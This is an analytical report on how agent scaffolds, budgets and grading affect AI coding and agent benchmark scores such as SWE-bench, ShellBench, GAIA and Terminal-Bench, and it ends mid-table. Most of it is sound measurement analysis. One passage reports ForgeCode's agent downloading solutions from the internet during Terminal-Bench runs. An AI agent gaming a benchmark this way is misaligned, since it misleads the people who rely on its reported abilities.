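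The open leaderboard has become less useful as a record of the best systems. In October 2025, SWE-bench's submission page still invited anyone to enter a system or model. SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the benchmark's submission repository, reports that since November 18, 2025, the Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have accepted submissions only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. EPAM couldn't have entered its record system under those rules, so commercial records after that date come mostly from developers' own announcements.

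OpenAI says in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first figure was OpenAI's own score for GPT-5, and the second was Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5. Vals AI ran both models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and measured GPT-5 at 69% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.4%. The gap between the models was 7.4 points in that scaffold and 6 points in their developers' setups, so better models can explain the whole rise. The developers' setups raised both scores by about five points, which affected the level of the record much more than its growth.

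The developers' figures also cover different tasks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's score comes from 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 didn't run reliably on OpenAI's machines. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been 71.5% instead of 74.9%. Leaving them out probably made much less difference than that, since they aren't necessarily harder than the rest.

Progress in the locked scaffold then sped up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% in Vals AI's tests, 27.2 points above GPT-5. It used fewer tokens per task, about 512,000 compared with 575,000, and finished in three minutes instead of nearly four, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. The biggest improvement was on the 42 tasks that programmers had expected to take one to four hours. GPT-5 solved 26% of these and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98%.

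However, a gain that comes from the model isn't always a gain in ability. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of 138 hard tasks (59.4%), mostly tests that reject correct fixes. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what some of the tests required, but leaked fixes in its training data could also have helped.

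In Vals AI's tests, recent models no longer score higher in their developers' own products than in the bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The larger gap described above for GPT 5.5 doesn't seem to come only from its longer runs in mini-SWE-agent. In Factory, another commercial scaffold, it ran nearly as long, almost seven minutes per task, but scored only 76.2%, about the same as in Codex.

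Scaffold gaps were wider in 2025. In its newsletter essay on benchmarking, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed the Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with open weights. The GPT-5 figure fits Martinez and Franch's data, in which GPT-5's best entry is 65%, about ten points below OpenAI's own score. Epoch says the scaffold affects performance more than any other part of a benchmark's setup. That claim is about testing a given model, so new models could still have driven the records.

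Epoch's testing history doesn't provide a cleaner measurement of the scaffold's effect. Epoch reran key models after its February 2026 upgrade, but its changelog doesn't give scores from before and after. Even with those scores, nobody could credit any improvement to the scaffold alone, because Epoch changed the test environments and token limits at the same time.

gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) quotes 68% for GPT-5.1 in Epoch's scaffold, compared with 76.3% from OpenAI, and attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. That goes too far, since OpenAI also chooses the other settings in its tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has reported improvements of up to 3% on this benchmark just from using a different API. Still, Epoch's figure doesn't look like an accident. Vals AI, another independent tester using a simple scaffold, got 69.8% for GPT-5.1 in mini-SWE-agent,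 and the two testers' scores for GPT-5.2 were also within two points of each other, at 74% and 75.8%.

By September 2026, ten models had scored 92% or more in Vals AI's tests, including one that cost two cents per task, and Vals AI stopped running new models on the benchmark. With so few failures left, even an excellent new scaffold could add only a few points.

### The same questions on a harder benchmark

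As scores on SWE-bench Verified neared the maximum, developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025. Its 731 public tasks come from larger and more varied programs, and across the whole benchmark the human solutions change an average of 107 lines of code in four files. On the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, all models initially ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. GPT-5 ranked first, solving 23.3% of the tasks, while the older GPT-4o solved 4.9%.

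GPT-5 now scores 41.78% on the same leaderboard, with no new model and no announced change of scaffold. The likely reason is a larger budget. Scale ran some models with a capped cost and a limit of 50 turns (rounds of action and response), and others with no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. An interim version of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* table listed GPT-5 at 36.3% under the looser limits. The further rise to 41.78% has no obvious explanation, though it is only slightly larger than the margins of error could explain.

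Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 18.4 points under the original conditions, and the later runs raised GPT-5's score by another 18.5. In log-odds, which account for the low starting score, changing the model had about twice the effect. Even with the same scaffold, scores are a poor way to compare models if the budget varies. Scale Labs lists GPT-5.2 at 29.94%, almost 12 points below the older GPT-5, and different limits are a more plausible explanation than a weaker model.

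The scaffold also varies within the table. The five highest scores come from mini-SWE-agent, while the older results come from SWE-agent. Comparing the top of the table with the middle therefore means comparing scaffolds and possibly budgets as well as models.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, tested some of the same models in Terminus-2, which also gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also includes the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and runs of OpenAI's models in Codex. The table below compares these results with Scale's, all as percentages of the public tasks solved.

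| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | Scale Labs | CAIS, Codex | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | – | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | – | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 51.9 | – | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 45.9 | – | 51.6 |

Developers' scores aren't always the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better in Scale's than in OpenAI's. If the CAIS and Scale scores are the best valid ones for these two models, the elicitation gap under Terminus-2 is 8.6 points for GPT-5.4 and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the table, the gap is 15 points.

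The ranking of the two leading models also depends on who tested them. Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but loses by 7.2 points in Scale's runs, which used mini-SWE-agent for both. Both scaffolds are simple and neither belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, so neutrality is no reason to trust one result over the other. Scale's scores each have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the testers also used different environments and limits, so the scaffold may not be the only cause of the reversal. A buyer who chose between these two models based on one locked leaderboard would take a considerable risk.

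Codex helped the smaller OpenAI models most. It added 4.2 points to GPT-5.4, 12.4 to the mini version and 14.7 to the nano version. The full model led the nano model by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. CAIS reports a gain of 25% for the older GPT-5. This pattern resembles SWE-bench Verified, where newer models depended less on the scaffold, but the evidence here comes from one developer's models and its own scaffold.

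CAIS also used Codex to test how much of OpenAI's advantage came from the scaffold. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 was 7.2 points higher than the model's score in Terminus-2. Using Codex closed 4.2 points of that gap and left 3 unexplained. For the nano model, Codex closed nearly all of the gap.

The record score on SWE-bench Pro rose even faster than the one on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise of 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. The 23.3% was GPT-5's launch score, but GPT-5 solved 41.78% of the tasks in Scale's later runs, so about a third of the rise needed no new model. The remaining 38.5 points reflect both newer models and any changes their developers made to the setup, and no published pair of scores separates the two effects.

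By October 2026, the best developer-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the AI company Morph. The highest score on Scale's leaderboard was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The 28-point difference mostly shows how far a third-party leaderboard can fall behind, since Scale hadn't tested Claude Opus 5.5. It isn't an elicitation gap, because the two scores belong to different models.

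The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, some because the tests reject good solutions and others because they accept incomplete ones. It recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. In September, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a checked set of 642 tasks, which researchers have since used to compare three scaffolds. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tasks written from scratch, still uses mini-SWE-agent as the common scaffold. According to Epoch AI, each model gets a separate row for every level of reasoning effort and runs the full set of tasks four times.

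## When models and scaffolds are tested in many combinations, which matters more?

Several teams have run the same models in several scaffolds under matched conditions and reached conflicting conclusions. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in scores in one experiment and less than 0.5% in another. The measured effects differ less than those percentages suggest. Moving a model between two competent scaffolds usually changes its score by ten points or less. That can reorder the top of a leaderboard where the leaders are a few points apart, but it is small compared with the 40 points or more that can separate strong models from weak ones.

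### Experiments with large scaffold effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is often cited as evidence that scaffolds matter a lot. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for it, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

HAL's most striking differences, which Zhang and colleagues collected from the leaderboard, come from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. When the scaffold changed from SWE-agent to HAL Generalist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. But the two scaffolds are badly matched, because SWE-agent was built for repairing code, whereas HAL Generalist makes the model write Python for every action, even a web search.

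Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. The same model was better at fixing bugs with either scaffold.

The original HAL study included many runs but compared few scaffolds. Five of its nine benchmarks had only one scaffold, and Kapoor and colleagues discarded one of the two on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because it leaked data. That left three benchmarks on which to compare scaffolds.

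The regression by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues described earlier used a later version of the leaderboard, with 18 models and more scaffolds. Once price and benchmark were included, scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL Generalist on some benchmarks for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a good choice of scaffold could lower the price as much as two years of progress would.

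The benefit varied across benchmarks and models. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, another specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that many of their results are relative to HAL Generalist. The same specialist scaffolds would have looked far better against an even cruder baseline, such as one without tools.

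Zhang and colleagues generalized from observations like these in their "Binding Constraint Thesis", which holds that on long tasks, among models of comparable ability, the choice of scaffold often changes scores at least as much as the choice of model. They reason that a model receives only the information the scaffold passes to it, and a long task offers many chances for the scaffold to leave something out. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still depends on the scaffold for information about the ones it makes.

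To test the thesis, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarized old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full one also checked its own work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% with the minimal scaffold and 65.5% with the full one, a gain of 13 points. The other two models gained 8.5 points each. With the same scaffold, the three models scored within five points of each other. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation and the model for 3%, by the method described earlier.

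This is a clean experiment, but even its best scaffold was weak. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the full scaffold. The older GPT-5.2 solved 75.8% of SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI ran it in mini-SWE-agent, which has none of the full scaffold's safeguards. The 100 tasks have roughly the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark, so task difficulty is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A more likely cause is the limit of 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per response. The grid therefore shows how much good design can help an agent working under tight limits, but it is less informative about the choice between two scaffolds that people actually use.

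*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace, reports a 28-point gap between one model's scores in two different scaffolds. Starace published his hypotheses before collecting the data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts per question. One scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The third writes a complete plan and then carries it out. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the planner, actor and rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct.

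The 28-point gap leaves out runs that crashed because of a fault involving Anthropic's service. The fault stopped many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two scaffolds that plan. The study's primary analysis counts these runs as failures, which reduces the gap to 14 points. Counting them lowers a scaffold's score for a fault it didn't cause, but leaving them out could inflate the score if runs on harder questions crashed more often. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

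The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Those two raised Claude Opus 4.7's log-odds of success by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29. Since they organize the work differently but have the same tools, the tools may explain as much of the gap as the planning does.

The gap also varied a lot between models. In the primary analysis of Level 2, it was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

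### Experiments with large model effects

ShellBench is the largest complete comparison of models and ready-made scaffolds among these studies. Koc and colleagues wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and web pages. They tested twelve models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model could not run in one scaffold, which left 53,100 runs. Each scaffold ran as shipped, with its default tools.

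Model averages range from 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while scaffold averages range only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. The scaffold alone accounts for 0.36% of the variation in scores, and the interaction between scaffold and model, including noise, accounts for 4%. Individual pairs can still score far from what the averages would predict. For example, Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code, 9.2 points below its average across scaffolds.

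Six of the authors help maintain OpenClaw, which ranked first, so they have an interest in that result. OpenClaw leads Pi by only a hundredth of a point, and it drops to fourth of five without the criteria on naming sources and using outdated information. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leading models, also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, although it agreed with human raters on 90% of the criteria they checked. Problems like these could move a model or scaffold by a few places, but they couldn't produce a 44-point range between models.

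Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, testing eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks at a cost of more than $300,000. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst scaffolds, which was 0.087.

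Several features of the design favor the model over the scaffold. The eight models range from GPT-5 nano to the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores were bound to vary widely. Some of the benchmarks began as plain question-and-answer tests, where a scaffold can make less difference. Averaging over 54 benchmarks also hides the effects of a scaffold that helps on some and hurts on others. Finally, each model ran only in its own developer's scaffold and in Terminus-2, which is open to any model, so no Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. On ShellBench, some of the largest drops came from such pairings.

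*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest scaffold effect. It tests three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode), with one attempt at each of 642 repaired coding tasks. The choice of model explains 2.7% of the variance, and the choice of scaffold explains 0.3%.

Both figures are tiny because the total variation, as in other studies of individual attempts, includes task difficulty and luck. The task accounts for 32% of the total, and the task, model and scaffold together leave 65% unexplained. Of the variation due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

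MedicalHarness falls in between. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. These shares varied widely by type of task. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40% when agents had to find a fact in a long patient history. On long data-processing jobs, agents succeeded so rarely that noise accounted for 40%, more than the model did.

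### How close the models are

The studies conflict mostly because some compared models that were further apart in ability than others. ShellBench's full table of scores is public, so anyone can check this by repeating the calculation with fewer models. The table below shows the results of doing so, along with the two coding experiments. The row for Dan and colleagues leaves out the variation due to tasks and luck.

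| Models compared | Best minus worst model average (points) | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction and noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, eleven models | 43.7 | 95.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Koc and colleagues, top five | 15.1 | 65.6 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 8.5 | 80.3 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Koc and colleagues, top four | 3.8 | 14.6 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 1.8 | 3.0 | 87.6 | 9.5 |
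| Koc and colleagues, top three | 1.1 | 1.7 | 55.4 | 43.0 |

ShellBench seems to refute the Binding Constraint Thesis when the analysis includes all eleven models that ran in every scaffold, but it supports the thesis when the same runs are limited to the top three models. Removing just Muse Wonder Full, which takes the set from five models to four, cuts the model's share from about two-thirds to about one-seventh.

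This also exposes a weakness in the thesis, which applies only to models of comparable ability. The closer two models are, the less variation in scores the choice between them can explain. If their averages were identical, even a half-point scaffold effect would outweigh the effect of the model. Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no independent test of comparability. They chose their three models from a leaderboard, where the scores already depend on scaffolds.

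For a buyer choosing among the top few models, however, the scaffold matters more than the model, as the thesis claims. Averaged over scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol score within 1.1 points of one another on ShellBench, while changing the scaffold moves each model's score by between 5.3 and 11.5 points. The wider comparison is the relevant one for someone asking why this year's models beat last year's.

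### Bad matches and missing answers

The scaffold effect ranges from about one point for GLM-5.3 to nearly 48 for o4-mini. The largest effects mostly come from model-scaffold pairs in which something went wrong.

Claude Code is the clearest example on ShellBench. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.1 points below its average, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average. The three OpenAI models also made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than they did on average. Excluding Claude Code removes about three-quarters of the variation among the top three models, and the model and the scaffold account for roughly equal shares of the rest.

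Five of the twelve models got their best score in Claude Code, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models, even though it has the lowest average of the five scaffolds. The average over models hides this almost completely, so it doesn't show that Claude Code is a bad scaffold. The leading models didn't need their developers' own scaffolds. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best in Hermes, and GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi.

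Sometimes a model does badly in a scaffold because it often fails to deliver an answer. Koc and colleagues report that Muse Wonder Full left no usable files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, compared with 0.4% or less in every other scaffold. Among the runs that did leave files, it passed about 47%, almost exactly its average across scaffolds. Gemini 4 Carbon shows the same pattern in its two worst scaffolds, leaving nothing in about 13% of its Claude Code runs and 14% of its Pi runs. Among the runs that left files, it passed about 62% in Claude Code and 63% in Pi, as good as in the other scaffolds.

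This doesn't explain every drop. The OpenAI models nearly always delivered something in Claude Code and still did worse.

Wang and colleagues measured missing answers more directly, on medical calculations and on questions about long patient histories. For each model, they measured how much the answer rate (the share of runs that produced an answer) varied across scaffolds, and how much scores varied on the questions that every scaffold answered. The answer rate varied more in nine of ten cases. In eight of the ten, scores on the shared questions differed by 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by as much as 54.

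Their logs show some of the causes. With the model Qwen3.6, the scaffold ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the medical calculations. Hermes required the model to search for its tools, and when the researchers turned this off, Qwen3.6's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%. They also built a scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time. When they switched off summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6 exceeded its context limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its score fell by 39 points. On the medical calculations, which are much shorter, removing the summaries made no clear difference.

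So a scaffold can have a very large effect when it lacks something the task requires, and a small one once it has the basics. HAL Generalist and the minimal scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' grid both lacked useful features. The five scaffolds on ShellBench are all finished products, which helps explain why their averages are so close.

Even a scaffold released as a finished product can fail with a particular model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the medical browser tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but solved 26% of them in Claude Code. It used about 100,000 tokens per run in Codex and about four million in Claude Code, so it evidently stopped early in Codex.

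Grading rules can also enlarge a scaffold effect. On ShellBench's restaurant task, models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name all the files behind the decision. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. That difference would matter to a user who wanted the sources, but it has little to do with the ability to choose a restaurant.

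### Ceilings, newer models and cost

A scaffold's effect is harder to see when scores are high. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved between 96% and 97.7% of the tasks, so its three scaffolds could hardly have differed by ten points. Inkling had more room to vary, and its score ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. The difference is only 7.5 points, but Inkling failed about 102 tasks in Pi and 54 in OpenCode. The same change in log-odds would raise a model's score from 50% to 67%.

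Ceilings also compress the gaps between models, so they don't explain why the model mattered more than the scaffold. Converting the nine scores to log-odds, which largely corrects for the ceiling, raises the model's share from 80% to 87%. That share is so large because Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, the remaining differences are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the six scaffold comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is statistically significant, with a gap of 1.7 points.

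Task difficulty also affects the gaps between models. Shi and colleagues found that frontier models had the smallest advantage over weaker ones on the easiest and hardest tasks, and the largest on tasks of medium difficulty. A benchmark with mostly very easy and very hard tasks will therefore make the choice of model look less important than it is.

Newer models might also depend less on their scaffolds. The largest swings, on HAL, involve models from 2025, and the SWE-bench record is also consistent with this. But the newer experiments also used more mature scaffolds and different tasks, so we can't tell which of these changes reduced the scaffolds' effect.

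Comparisons within a single study give little support to the idea that stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted this pattern and tested it on three Claude models of increasing strength. With crashed runs excluded, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus had little room to improve on the easier questions, and the harder ones may have left more room for the scaffold to affect its score.

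On ShellBench, the typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is 9.9 points among the top five models and 6.2 among all eleven. Much of this difference comes from the scoring scale, because the same change in log-odds is worth fewer points near the bottom. GPT-6 Luna's scores are close to the bottom and span 6.2 points, while GPT-6 Astra's span 9.9, yet the two spans are equal in log-odds. Stronger models don't seem to depend more on their scaffolds, though their scores still vary with the scaffold used.

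Reasoning effort, another form of elicitation, mattered less for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points on ShellBench between its lowest and highest effort settings, about three times the gap between its best and worst scaffolds. The three leading models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points from higher effort, less than they gained from a better scaffold. A study that varies only the scaffold therefore misses much of the gain that elicitation can give a mid-range model.

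Scaffolds differ more in cost than in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, yet it scored 2.9 points higher in Pi. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and twice as many in mini-SWE-agent, though its accuracy differed by only 1.5 points. The difference in cost helps reconcile their results with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who compared systems at equal prices. A scaffold that reaches the same score for half the money has an advantage only when the comparison accounts for price.

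The choice of model also affects cost, often more than the choice of scaffold does. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra cost about six times as much per attempt as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only one percentage point higher. A buyer would save more by switching from Astra to Sol than by keeping Astra and using its cheapest scaffold.

### Which rankings survive a change of scaffold

Eleven models have results in all five ShellBench scaffolds, which makes 55 pairs to compare. In 44 of those pairs, the order of the two models never reverses between scaffolds, though one pair ties in one scaffold. For example, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 in every scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 always beats Claude Sonnet 5.5.

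The other eleven pairs change order at least once, and five of them involve Muse Wonder Full. It beats Gemini 4 Carbon in Pi despite averaging 11 points less, and loses to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code despite averaging 12 points more. Among the remaining ten models, no pair with averages more than 3.2 points apart changes order. On this benchmark, a lead of four or five points usually holds when the scaffold changes, but if one of the models works badly with a particular scaffold, even a lead of 11 or 12 points can reverse.

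Which model ranks first depends on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra leads in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. Astra beats Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. A typical score varies by about two points between attempts, and each average covers several attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain a swing of that size.

The other experiments also show that rankings of closely matched models are unreliable. On Level 2 of GAIA, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 76% to 69% with ReAct, but Gemini wins by 86% to 82% when the scaffold plans before acting. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, each of the three models comes first in one of the three scaffolds. Some of those leads mean very little. For example, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by one success in 200 attempts.

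Gundlach and colleagues found less reassuring results for larger gaps. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, barely better than chance. Rankings stayed largely stable on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but changed substantially on most of the benchmarks. Many of these comparisons were between HAL Generalist and a scaffold built for the benchmark, so they probably overstate how much rankings would change between two good general-purpose scaffolds.

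The evidence for ranking scaffolds is even weaker. Wang and colleagues looked for the best scaffold for each of five models on four kinds of medical task. The top scaffold's lead was clearly larger than chance could explain in only two of those 20 cases, and both times the top scaffold was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B. On ShellBench, the averages of the top four scaffolds are within 0.2 points of one another.

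## How far can elicitation move the score of one model?

Changing the setup around a model can move its score on agent tasks by 20 or 30 points. Shifts that large usually happen when the original scaffold suits the model badly. When the original scaffold already works reasonably well, the gain is more often two to eight points, although it can be much larger on puzzles and games that let the agent test its ideas as it goes. On multiple-choice exam questions, the setup hardly matters.

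### What each technique adds

Two studies tried several techniques on the same models using Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.4 in a scaffold that offered only a command line. They developed a better scaffold with four new parts, then tested each part alone in the original scaffold.

| Part added to the bare scaffold | Score (%) | Change (points) |
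|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | – |
| Long-term memory | 75.3 | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0 | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9 | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4 | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0 | +7.3 |

The memory holds 12 lessons about cases agents easily get wrong. The new tool is a more elaborate command line that points out requirements it finds in nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, makes the agent check its work once more before finishing. The system prompt is a list of general working rules. Some rules rely on the other three parts, which may be why the prompt lowered the score when used alone.

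The three positive changes sum to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts push the agent toward the same final check, so the agent wastes turns repeating that check. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full scaffold 53.3%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points, and luck could have changed how the parts ranked.

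Adding tools doesn't always help. In one case that Zhang and colleagues collected, the web-hosting company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. In another, adding a search assistant raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by about two points.

In the other study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked at retrying. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini the same bare scaffold and a budget of about five attempts per task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. In the first column of results, the agent had to judge its own work. In the second, it could use the benchmark's hidden tests, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

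| Use of the budget | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five successive revisions | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Rewriting the scaffold for all tasks together | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Making five separate attempts added 4.1 points when the model chose which one to submit, and 14.4 points when the choice was based on test results. The models often produced a correct solution but failed to identify it as correct. On questions with short answers, a scaffold can submit the most common answer, but two correct programs rarely match word for word, so coding agents need some kind of judge.

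Without the tests, revising an answer added only 1.1 points, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 73%. With the tests, revision worked better than any other method. Checking and retrying therefore help most when the check is reliable. A programmer who already has good tests can expect some of the larger gain, but a leaderboard entry that used the hidden tests would be using the same tests that grade it.

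The evidence that combining several models raises scores is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, adding models from other companies put Claude 3.7 Sonnet about four points above its best solo entry. But a custom scaffold did about as well without the other models, so they may not have been necessary.

More reasoning effort gave some mid-range models large gains on ShellBench, but it can also be wasted. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons longer, used 138,000. Extra effort also takes time. Lin and colleagues' scaffold added 7.3 points to GPT-5.4 at high effort but only 2.3 at extra-high effort, where more attempts ran past the one-hour limit.

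### One model in nine Terminal-Bench entries

On Terminal-Bench's open leaderboard, these choices can put two entries for the same model more than 20 percentage points apart. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on version 2.0 of the benchmark, with scores ranging from 58% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, a commercial scaffold. The model scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold.

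Both ends of that 21.8-point range are doubtful. Terminal-Bench found that ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several attempts, and scored those attempts as zero. The next entry, Capy, scored 75.3%.

The Claude Code score was too low because of faults in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Eight had allowed too little memory, time or computing power for at least one valid approach, and others had broken downloads or instructions that didn't match the tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 70.1% on the new version, a rise of 12.1 points. The same model's score in Terminus 2 rose by only 0.9 points, to 63.8%. Claude Code had trailed Terminus 2 by about five points and now leads by about six.

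Such reversals seem to have been unusual. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions and found almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.958.

If Capy's 75.3% is the best valid score for Claude Opus 4.6 on version 2.0, it beats the model's score with Terminus 2 by 12.4 points. Even this gap overstates what a typical scaffold builder would gain, because it uses the best of several teams' results, and each team could choose its own reasoning effort. Epoch AI's chart shows all the submitted runs, but its leaderboard lists only the best one for each model.

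In a more controlled test, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one model on Terminal-Bench tasks in five ready-made scaffolds and changed nothing else. The scores ranged from 33.3% to 60.7%. A separate, simple starter scaffold scored 24.1%.

The Terminal-Bench team has also run several models both in their developers' scaffolds and in Terminus 2. In the table, the figures for the two GPT-5.4 models and Claude Opus 4.6 are Snorkel AI's for version 2.1, and the rest are from Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard.

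| Model | Developer's scaffold (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1 | 36.9 | +29.2 |
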